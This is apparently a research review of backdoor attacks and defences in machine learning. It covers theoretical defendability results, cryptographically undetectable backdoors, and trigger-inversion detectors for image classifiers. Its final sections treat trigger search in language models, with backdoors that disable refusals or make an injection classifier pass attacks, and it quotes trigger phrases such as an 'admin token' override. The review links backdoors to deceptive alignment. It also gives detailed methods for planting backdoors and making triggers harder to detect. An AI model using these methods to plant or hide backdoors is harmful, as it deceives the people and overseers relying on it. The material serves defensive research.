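The voting method comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), where the attacker replaces a fraction η of the training examples to cause an error on one test input. The best achievable error in that setting is proportional to dη. Christiano and colleagues also give a method that doesn't use retraining, in which the defender picks a random function from F, strongly favouring functions close to f′, and compares its answer with f′(x′). This gives almost the same guarantee. In both methods, the defender replaces a suspiciously odd function with a more typical one that behaves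 similarly on most inputs.

For a neural network, the VC dimension d is roughly comparable to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article to the paper. If so, the theorem covers a network with a billion parameters only when ε is well below one in a billion. A secret random string probably meets that condition, because ordinary users almost never type it. If the trigger is instead any request about tax law, it might appear in one in a thousand of a chatbot's requests, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The guarantee may be too pessimistic, though, because networks usually learn from far fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests, and retraining would benefit from this too.

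### When the defender has limited time

The learner in the main theorem can take exponential time, so it can be impractical for large inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy reaches any desired confidence whenever ε is below one over some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ.

If a class is efficiently PAC learnable, it is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the same retrain-and-vote procedure. Of the theorems, this result is the closest to the informal argument about learnability. The procedure can still take a lot of computation, since the proof requires 922 retrained functions for δ = 1%.

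A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of 2^n random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. Because the functions differ so much, the attacker has no legal move and the defender wins by accepting every input, yet no efficient learner can predict a random function. In a less trivial version, each function may also have one exception written into its description. The attacker then always has a legal move, but the defender can read the description and reject that input. Both proofs assume that programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a standard cryptographic assumption could replace this one, but they have no natural example of such a class.

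Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives 1/2^k of them. The defender rejects any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

For example, with trees of at most 100 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the defender rejects an input if its leaf receives at most one in 10,000 inputs, which means the leaf is at a depth of at least 14. A random input to the original tree rarely gets that deep, because 100 such leaves together receive at most 1% of inputs. The trigger, however, must reach a deep leaf in the backdoored tree. If its leaves in the two trees were both shallow, many other inputs would share both leaves with it, and the trees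 would disagree on all of them. The proof requires ε to be below one in 100 million here, but the test takes only as long as running the tree once, whereas any learner would have to look at many examples.

This test examines how the function computes its answer, which Christiano and colleagues call a "mechanistic" approach. An example from Thomas Read shows why this approach may be harder elsewhere. The original function outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the backdoored one differs only on a string of 1s that ends in a 0. The obvious way to write the backdoored function includes a check for a long row of 1s, which is easy to notice because it almost never succeeds on random inputs. Read found an equivalent formula in which each logic gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight on random inputs. A monitor that looks for a single gate in a rare state would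 miss the trigger, although rewriting the formula first might reveal it.

### Hiding the trigger from the defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, efficient backdoor defence is impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. These circuits are networks of logic gates and are about as expressive as neural networks.

One tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function. An ordinary pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. "Puncturing" the key at x\* gives a modified key that works on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on x\*. The other tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.

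The original function is an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key. The backdoored version is an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and a stored answer for x\*, which is the opposite of the correct one. The proof that the defender can't tell the two apart uses a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x\*. This circuit behaves the same as the original, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored answer, and the defender can't tell which answer is correct because the correct answer looks random without the full key.

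The two functions disagree on only one of the 2^n inputs. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, because d grows only polynomially while ε shrinks exponentially, so the obstacle is purely computational. It doesn't come from an elaborate trigger, since the trigger is one fixed string that the defender is given.

This result is a worst case. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still impractical, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. But they consider it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how such networks compute their answers. They also note that a defender with the full key could easily detect the trigger, so records of how a model was made might help.

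### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input because earlier work had shown that judging a model without one can be hopeless. That work, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), describes a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The dishonest trainer wants to sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as adding a few pence to the requested amount.

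Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's output and approves the loan. Someone who can only query the model cannot efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original classifier. Seeing many triggered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one either.

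This trigger is complex because it varies with the input and is computationally hard to produce. But it need not be hard to recognise, because the public key is inside the model and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights. A defender who found the check could run it on every incoming application. Retraining might also help, because ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so a network trained on the model's answers to them would be unlikely to learn the check.

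The second construction is undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights and the training data, as long as certain lattice problems are hard to solve. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random weights that training leaves unchanged. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but generates these weights so that they look ordinary and contain a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction flips the network's answer.

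Here the trigger is simple to apply because the attacker adds the same small set of numbers to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy the trigger onto any other input. So a backdoor can be provably undetectable by inspection even though its trigger is the same in every input.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that the guarantee needs a single hidden layer with weights from a known random distribution, so it doesn't cover networks after ordinary training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must again be random and frozen, and it must also compress the input. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Their backdoor also has a different effect. Adding a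 secret set of numbers to any input changes the input a lot but leaves the output almost unchanged. They also point out that, in the 2022 lattice-based construction, people without the secret can efficiently find changes at least as effective as the attacker's.

A defender who can't detect a backdoor by inspecting the model may still be able to stop it at run time, by getting a safe answer without deciding whether the model is backdoored. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

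*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this weakness by querying the model far from the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, fits a straight line to the model's answers there, and uses it to estimate the answer at the input. Repeating this and taking the median protects against the occasional bad point. Each point looks like a random ordinary input, on which the model is probably accurate, so the attacker gains little by corrupting the model's answers near one chosen input.

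This method allows the attacker to choose the input, so the trigger need not be random, but it requires the true labels to have a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for labels close to linear functions, polynomials or functions in a class that includes shallow decision trees. Recognising purple cars in photographs does not obviously fit any of these cases. In the basic linear method, small errors in the model can also grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

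### What the theorems mean for complex triggers

In the defendability game, the defender gets the same guarantee against a patch, a writing style or a topic if the triggers have the same ε and the model comes from the same class. The form of the trigger matters only indirectly. A trigger that occurs often in normal use has a larger ε, and one that needs a complicated check may require a richer class of functions, with a higher d or more room for obfuscation. A topic may therefore be worse for the defender than a random string because it is more common, even if the network learns both equally easily.

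Other theorems take the trigger into account. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) assumes that the learner knows the set of possible trigger functions and can minimise errors under the worst of them. With enough data, the learner can then either train a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. The number of examples needed depends on a VC dimension calculated from the classifiers and the triggers together, so allowing for more kinds of trigger can increase the amount of data needed.

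*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which a rule decides which inputs are triggers and affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. To install such a backdoor, an attacker must train a model that tells triggers from other inputs, which amounts to learning the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be installed by poisoning. If a rule can be installed, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it too by running the same training procedure.

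Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used one of two secret rules. The easier rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The harder rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the easier rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the harder rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

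This supports part of the informal argument, because learnability prevents an attacker who can only poison labels from installing a cryptographic trigger. But such an attacker can still install many complex triggers, including the HiddenKiller sentence template and the StyleBkd writing styles. The defender's accuracy was close to the attacker's on both (84% against 86% for HiddenKiller, and 80% against 79% for StyleBkd).

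Kaneko states that the theorem covers reconstructing the rule once the defender has examples of the trigger, but not obtaining those examples or detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with the randomness of training, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. These exclusions make the theorem compatible with the impossibility results, because the attacker who defeats run-time defence for circuits chooses the function directly, which a poisoner cannot do.

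### The random-trigger assumption

If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, defence would be impossible in general. The attacker could find two functions that disagree on only a few inputs, choose one of those inputs as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender could not tell which function was the original. Drawing the trigger at random prevents this strategy, because the attacker can no longer choose an input on which the two functions disagree.

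It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on a single secret string and 0 on everything else, and all strings are equally likely. An attacker who saw x\* first could choose the function whose secret string is x\*, then backdoor it by moving the 1 to another random string. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see a function with a random secret string and an unrelated input. No strategy could do better than random guessing, even though d is only 1.

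Retrain-and-vote also depends on the trigger being random, because the learner's error limit is an average over random inputs. Voting doesn't help with an input that nearly every retrained function gets wrong, and an attacker who can choose the trigger can look for such an input. For example, functions trained on small samples might misclassify a rare road sign as a speed-limit sign. If the attacker makes the backdoored model do the same, the vote will match its output and the defender will accept the input. Real attackers choose their triggers, and semantic triggers give them many unusual but natural inputs to choose from.

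Christiano and colleagues have doubts about the assumption too. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and uncooperatively once it recognises that training is over. The trigger for that change would not be random, because it would depend on the system's own reasoning about its situation. They suspect that retrain-and-vote works in the game partly because fresh samples avoid the random trigger, and that retraining could reproduce whatever made the first system deceptive. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, but have few examples of them.

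The Alignment Research Center describes the underlying problem as a choice between an unrestricted attacker, who always wins, and a restricted one, who may be unrealistic. It suggests replacing the random trigger with other restrictions. The attacker might have limited computing power, or have to use a trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The defender might get a record of the attacker's computation. The original function might have to come from training on a data set that the attacker can partly alter. That last version is close to the problem that Hanneke and colleagues had already solved, but their error bound also averages over randomly drawn test inputs.

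## Reconstructing the trigger in image classifiers

In the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the defender receives an input that may be the trigger. But someone who downloads an image classifier usually has only the model and some ordinary images. Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger from these by searching for a change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on every image.

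Trigger inversion has a strong record. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. It calls inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that inversion methods won 9 of 11 rounds of that competition.

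### How Neural Cleanse works

Most of these methods build on one by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*. Their starting point is that a backdoor is a shortcut. In a clean model, it normally takes a large change to make every image look like a speed-limit sign. If the model has a backdoor for that class, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on every image can be no larger than the trigger. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method tries them all:

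1. Pick a class t and treat it as the attacker's possible target.
2. Search for a mask m and a pattern p that send images from all other classes to t, while keeping the mask small.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Flag any class whose mask is unusually small compared with the others.

The second step uses the formula for a patch, T(x) = x · (1 − m) + p · m, except that the mask can now take any value between 0 and 1. This lets the search adjust the mask gradually. Over a set of clean images, it minimises

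L(f(T(x)), t) + λ · |m|

The loss L is low when the model assigns the altered images to class t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it covers. λ sets the penalty for a large mask, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the images. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates and makes the small adjustment to m and p that would reduce the total fastest.

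The fourth step needs a definition of "unusually small". Neural Cleanse takes the median mask size and measures how far each mask is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

|mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

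Suppose a classifier with ten classes produces masks of size 20, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 102.5. The distances from it are 82.5, 12.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5, and their median is 7.5. The first class scores 82.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 7.4, and the method flags it.

Suppose the attacker used a spread-out trigger instead, and the smallest mask that reproduces its effect has a size of 98. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the first class scores 4.5 / 11.1, or about 0.4. The model passes, even though the search may have found a pattern that activates the backdoor. With these numbers, any mask larger than about 80 would pass.

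Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models with triggers covering 7%. All six scored above 3, while the matching clean models scored below 2. In a model that reads handwritten digits, the search found a mask of size 12 in the same place as the real 16-pixel trigger. In one of the face-recognition models, the method still detected the backdoor, although the mask it found had a size of 311 and was in a different place from the real trigger, which had a size of 3,481.

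### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

The method works best if the trigger is small, fixed, and the same for every input. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the size limit with white squares on 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs. When the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for a model that recognises 1,283 faces. They also detected what they call complex triggers in all four models they tested, but these triggers were squares of randomly coloured pixels, which are still small, fixed patches.

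The outlier rule also has a weakness unrelated to the trigger's form. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoors, small masks were too common to stand out, although the search still reconstructed every trigger correctly.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared six detectors on a wider range of triggers. It trained 20 models of each kind on CIFAR-10 for each of three network designs, and the table adds up the results for the three designs. The paper's own method, also called BAN, and the earlier UNICORN (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) both look for traces of a backdoor beyond the pixels.

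| Kind of model (60 of each) | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by UNICORN | Flagged by BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed patch | 56 | 49 | 59 |
| Faint fixed picture over the whole image | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| Slight warp of the image | 34 | 55 | 59 |
| Different pattern for each image | 0 | 44 | 59 |
| Fewer shades of colour | 9 | 40 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse did worst on the input-dependent patterns, which came from Nguyen and Tran's pattern generator, and detected none of the 60 models that used them. This is expected, because Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on every image, and these backdoors need a different one for each. Reducing the number of colour shades also changes each image differently, and it detected only 9 of the 60 models with that trigger.

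Neural Cleanse detected the faint overlay in 59 of 60 models, which is more surprising because the overlay covers the whole image and so counts as complex. This is probably because an overlay fits the formula for a patch exactly, with a small mask value at every pixel. On a 32 × 32 image, an overlay with 10% opacity has a mask size of about 102, less than that of a solid 11 × 11 patch. A spread-out trigger can therefore defeat the outlier rule, as in the invented example, but spreading it out is not enough if the pattern is faint and always the same.

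Warps caused a different problem from the one in the example. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reconstructed a trigger for each pair of classes. In models with a warp backdoor, the triggers were small for clean and backdoored pairs alike, so the backdoored class did not stand out.

### Natural backdoors in clean models

A small mask doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues flagged the backdoored class in their face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, but they also flagged 23 others. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane and made the model label images "airplane".

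*TABOR* (2019), which refines the Neural Cleanse search, treats such false alarms as natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues explain that these can arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit a natural backdoor too, so a warning about one can still be useful, but it doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the model.

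Natural backdoors make it harder to extend Neural Cleanse to larger triggers. In the ten-class example, a defender could catch the backdoored class, whose mask has size 98, by flagging every class with a mask smaller than 99, but this would also flag two clean classes, with masks of 90 and 95. To detect large triggers without many false alarms, a defender needs something other than size to separate planted backdoors from natural ones.

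### Comparing features instead of sizes

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, propose examining what the reconstructed trigger consists of. One attack they consider makes a model label a cat as a bird whenever a butterfly is also in the picture. The butterfly can be large and can vary between pictures. The backdoor is detectable because the model labels these pictures "bird" based on features that birds don't have.

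Their method, EX-RAY, starts with a pattern that an existing inversion method has found, in this case one that turns cats into birds. It then makes two comparisons inside the network. Let g be the layers up to a chosen point and h the remaining layers. For ordinary cats and ordinary birds, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M over the features at that point for which

h(g(cat) · (1 − M) + g(bird) · M) = bird

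h(g(bird) · (1 − M) + g(cat) · M) = cat

In words, swapping the features in M between the two images also swaps the model's answers, so M marks the features that naturally distinguish the two classes. EX-RAY then computes a second mask from cats with and without the reconstructed pattern, to find the features through which the pattern works. If the two masks overlap heavily, the pattern probably just adds bird features or hides cat features, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. If they don't, EX-RAY flags the model. The swap has to work in both directions because a pattern can change a clean model's answer by suppressing cat features without adding bird features.

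Liu and colleagues compared EX-RAY with ABS, an older method that relies on the trigger's size, and gave ABS the best possible size limit. On attacks like the butterfly, ABS detected 71 of 100 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 45 of 100 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY raised the detections to 92 and cut the false alarms to 21. On another attack, whose trigger is a reflection like one seen in a window, adding EX-RAY raised overall accuracy from between 55% and 68% to between 80% and 85%. These are large improvements, but a defender who scanned mostly clean models would still get many false alarms.

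EX-RAY doesn't need the trigger to be small, but the inversion method it builds on must still find a pattern that works on many images. EX-RAY also depends on the trigger having different features from the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this by using pieces of a dog photograph as triggers for the class "dog". EX-RAY detected every model backdoored with either of the two smallest pieces, 80% of those with the next size up, and 50% of those with the largest. However, the largest piece also made clean models classify 70% of images as "dog", so an attacker would gain little from planting the backdoor. A trigger that resembled a third class but produced internal features close to the target's was a more realistic threat, and EX-RAY detected it 75% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

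### Searching beyond the pixels

UNICORN keeps the search for a small mask but lets it take place in a different representation of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues write a trigger as

T(x) = φ⁻¹(φ(x) · (1 − m) + p · m)

Here φ converts the image into the other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula for a patch. A colour filter changes nearly every pixel, but it may be a small, fixed change in some other representation. UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and another to act as φ⁻¹ while it searches for m and p.

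Such a flexible search could easily find changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor, so UNICORN adds several constraints. By default, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the altered image must look similar to the original. The trigger must also work through a small set of internal features, and these must determine the model's answer even when the other features come from a different image. Without this last constraint, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94.3% to 64.6%.

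With all the constraints in place, the triggers that UNICORN reconstructed for one network design worked on 99.95% of test images for a warp backdoor and on 94.6% to 97.5% for three colour filters, compared with 61.9% and 63.6% to 73.9% for triggers from Neural Cleanse. But a high success rate doesn't show that UNICORN can tell backdoored models from clean ones. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it flagged 55 of 60 models with a warp backdoor but also 20 of 60 clean models. UNICORN still requires the trigger to be a small change in some representation and to leave the image looking much the same. A trigger that adds a butterfly to the picture could easily break the second requirement.

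BAN looks for the effect of a backdoor inside the network and doesn't need to reconstruct an input pattern at all. It works in three steps:

1. Change the network's weights slightly, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored model, these errors tend to fall on the attacker's target class, because the changes partly activate the backdoor.
2. Split the features that reach the network's final layer into those that support correct answers and the rest. A penalty keeps the first group small.
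3. Run the altered network using only the second group. If its answers pile up on one class, flag the model.

BAN can handle input-dependent triggers because no step requires a pattern that works on every image. It detected 59 of the 60 models with such triggers. It mainly assumes that ordinary features and backdoor features are separable near the end of the network, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed split does not always match the real division between them. The defender also needs a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set.

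Their experiments also show that a defence can fail on simple triggers and still work on more sophisticated ones. BTI-DBF, another method that separates features inside the network, detected 19 of 20 models with input-dependent patterns and all 20 with reduced colour shades, but only 5 of 20 with a fixed patch and none of the 20 with a faint overlay. The method did not penalise the size of the first group of features, so it could put almost all of them there and leave nothing to examine. Adding a penalty raised the detections to 18 of 20 for patches and all 20 for overlays.

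Xu and colleagues think this reflects a wider problem. In their measurements, patches left much weaker traces in the late features than warps or input-dependent patterns did, so methods tuned to the strong traces of these newer attacks can miss patches, the oldest attack. If they are right, a defender who wants to cover both patches and newer attacks has to test on both.

### Why gradient search finds most triggers

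To find out why inversion works as well as it does, Zhu and colleagues measured each trigger's effective radius. This is the smallest disturbance to the trigger area that makes the model stop giving the attacker's answer, averaged over many images. Across ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor (r² = 0.60). Triggers with a larger radius were generally easier to detect.

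The explanation lies in how gradient descent searches. If many variations of a trigger also work, the real trigger sits at the bottom of a wide valley, and a search that starts almost anywhere nearby will reach it. If only near-exact copies work, the valley is so narrow that most starting points lead elsewhere, and even a search that comes close may step over it. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified problem with one variable, the chance of reaching the best solution grows with the width of the region around it. Their proof supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for real networks, which have far more variables.

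They then made a trigger less tolerant without changing how it looks, and the backdoors still worked. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the AUC of Neural Cleanse fell from 79.9% to 54.7%. The AUCs of two related methods, TABOR and K-arm, fell from about 85% to 56% and 60% respectively. The AUC of a fourth method, Pixel, fell less, from 91.8% to 80.2%. Making Neural Cleanse search in much smaller steps did not help.

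The patterns the searches did find overlapped with the real triggers by less than 20%. They also worked almost as well on clean models, which suggests that the searches had found natural backdoors instead of the planted one.

The less tolerant patch survived common kinds of image damage about as well as the original patch. After mild JPEG compression, its attack success rate was 69.4%, compared with 71.4% for the original. Under the strongest change in brightness, the rates were 69.2% and 74.6%. These results weaken the assumption in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that real attackers need tolerant triggers because images are often resized or compressed before they reach a model. A trigger can apparently be specific enough to hinder a gradient search and still be robust enough to use.

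This is a new reason to doubt that testing only on simple triggers is enough. The patch in this experiment was small, fixed and the same in every image, so it met all the conditions that Neural Cleanse seems to need. A defence that works on one patch may therefore fail on another that looks identical, if the model has learned to respond to the second more narrowly.

### Inversion since 2025

Later work has not settled how precise the reconstruction needs to be. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues for more precision because some newer attacks hide the trigger among the features of the original image, and an imprecise search may recover those features instead. It also finds that full-image triggers remain much harder to detect and repair than others. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) distinguishes recovering the planted trigger from recovering any trigger that activates the backdoor. It cites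 BELT, an attack that makes approximate versions of the trigger less effective while the exact one keeps working, which removes many of the substitutes a search would otherwise find.

Other researchers have extended inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers that are nearly invisible, including faint overlays. In its tests, Neural Cleanse took six hours and Pixel took eight, yet both performed worse than CLIP-Inspector. However, it recommends at least 1,000 images for a reliable search, whereas UNICORN used ten per class. According to *InverTune* (2025), its search can reconstruct spread-out patterns and even transformations of the whole image. But the search represents the trigger as one mask and one pattern, which is a poor fit for a trigger that differs from image to image.

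These methods have also been hard to transfer to other kinds of model. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and that the competing teams had to do substantial new work for each type of data.

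## Searching for the trigger in language models

Trigger inversion works on images partly because a search can change a pixel slightly, measure the effect and keep going in the direction that helps. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "tax" and "cat". A search can calculate how the model's internal representation of a token should change, but it then has to swap in a real token, which may not have the predicted effect.

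A defender also cannot try every string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than that of many current models, allows 32,000 possible triggers of one token but about 3 × 10²² of five. A topic or writing style covers an open-ended set of texts, so it does not correspond to any single string. The attacker's possible targets are also open-ended. Neural Cleanse can test each of ten image classes as the target, but nobody can list every behaviour that an attacker might give a chatbot.

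Ordinary instructions also make triggers harder to find, because a short phrase can change a model's behaviour much as a backdoor does. Hughes and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text makes a model answer in Spanish, whatever text follows. A search for phrases that change behaviour would return a huge number of these harmless instructions. This is one reason Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's objective, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. Some search methods try to do without this knowledge, with mixed success.

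### Vocabulary, gradient and curvature searches

For their July 2026 benchmark, Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. Some triggers were a single token, such as "pls" at the end of a prompt. Another was the suffix "biden", which they call semantic, although it is also a fixed string. They also used a complex trigger, prompts rewritten in exaggerated Gen Z slang, but the vocabulary scan they describe covers only the two suffixes.

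The scan attached each candidate trigger to a set of harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. The candidates were a prepared list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. The planted trigger had a high attack success rate in most of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both suffixes scored well above 90%.

However, many tokens that nobody had planted also worked. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger was only about halfway up the ranking. The backdoor training had made the models' refusals easier to bypass in general, so the scan could show that something was wrong with a model without identifying the attacker's trigger. A more careful attacker might avoid this side effect.

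Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) can search for longer strings. It uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, tests them on the model and keeps the best. On the backdoored models, it found suffixes that made the model comply, but it recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. Hughes and colleagues then added a reward for suffixes that rotate the model's "refusal direction", the pattern in its activations associated with refusing. The new suffixes worked better as attacks, but the recovery rate was still 0%. Both searches reward a string for its effect, and many strings besides the trigger have the same effect. Such strings also exist for clean models, much like the natural backdoors in image classifiers.

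Hughes and colleagues got better results using curvature. A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes, and curvature measures how the gradient changes. Their scan uses curvature to estimate how much a single token alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, whereas an accidental jailbreak would only weaken the refusal. Combining this estimate with a direct measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

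This suggests that planted triggers differ internally from strings that happen to have the same effect. But the scan missed more than half of the triggers, even though they were simple. It also requires a known behaviour that researchers can trace to particular weights. Because it scores one token at a time, it has no obvious way to represent a topic or a style. GCG can represent a phrase, but it also requires the trigger to be a string.

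### Test prompts for two fixed phrases

Instead of searching, a defender can list plausible triggers and try them all. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measures how well this works and compares the "RFC" trigger with a longer phrase. The study's adapters customise a 1.5-billion-parameter model to label prompts as "injection" (text meant to hijack an AI system) or "benign". The full RFC trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made the adapter label injections as benign. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones was enough for a reliable backdoor.

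The adapters tied the backdoor mainly to the rare word "RFC" rather than to the exact trigger phrase. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations with a section number activated it 96% of the time, compared with 17% for similar citations of other technical standards.

The detector puts each test phrase in front of a set of injections and records how often the adapter answers "benign". It then calculates two statistics from these rates:

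mean = average rate over all test phrases

gap = highest rate − mean

If one phrase out of 20 works 60% of the time and the rest never work, the mean is 3% and the gap is 57 percentage points. A backdoor that responds to a single phrase therefore shows up mainly in the gap, and one that responds to many phrases also raises the mean. The threshold for each statistic is the highest value among four clean adapters.

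The study tested 30 adapters, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. When the list left out the real trigger but included five other RFC citations, both statistics, the gap and the mean, detected all 30. With no RFC citations in the list, the gap detected 25 (83%) and the mean detected 26 (87%), still with no false alarms among the four clean adapters. Every adapter they missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for the backdoor to work reliably. The stronger backdoors were detectable because citations of other standards occasionally activated them too.

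The longer phrase, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", is mostly common words. The table compares adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples. In the last two rows, the test phrases include nothing close to either trigger.

| | RFC trigger (one adapter) | Longer phrase (three adapters) | Clean adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 67–90% | 0% |
| Success of other RFC citations | 92% | 1–3% | 0% |
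| Success of citations of other standards | 20% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 31.8 | 1.9–3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mean | 6.6% | 0.8–1.9% | 0.4% |

For the longer phrase, the gap did not distinguish the backdoored adapters from the clean one, whose gap was larger than those of two of the three backdoored adapters. The mean flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was right on the threshold. Adding RFC citations to the list would not have helped, although they had been enough to catch all 30 earlier adapters.

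This is an unusually direct test of whether a result carries over from one trigger to another. Both triggers are simple fixed strings in the same position, and the model, task, training settings and number of poisoned examples were also the same. The weaker attack doesn't explain the difference. RFC adapters with 20 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 73%, about the same as the weakest adapter with the longer phrase, and the test caught them all without using any RFC citations. A defence can therefore fail to carry over even between two simple triggers.

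The evidence is still thin because it comes from three adapters and one alternative phrase. The phrases also differ in length, subject and the rarity of their words, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The study suggests that the model can rely on a single rare word if the trigger contains one, and otherwise has to learn a combination of words.

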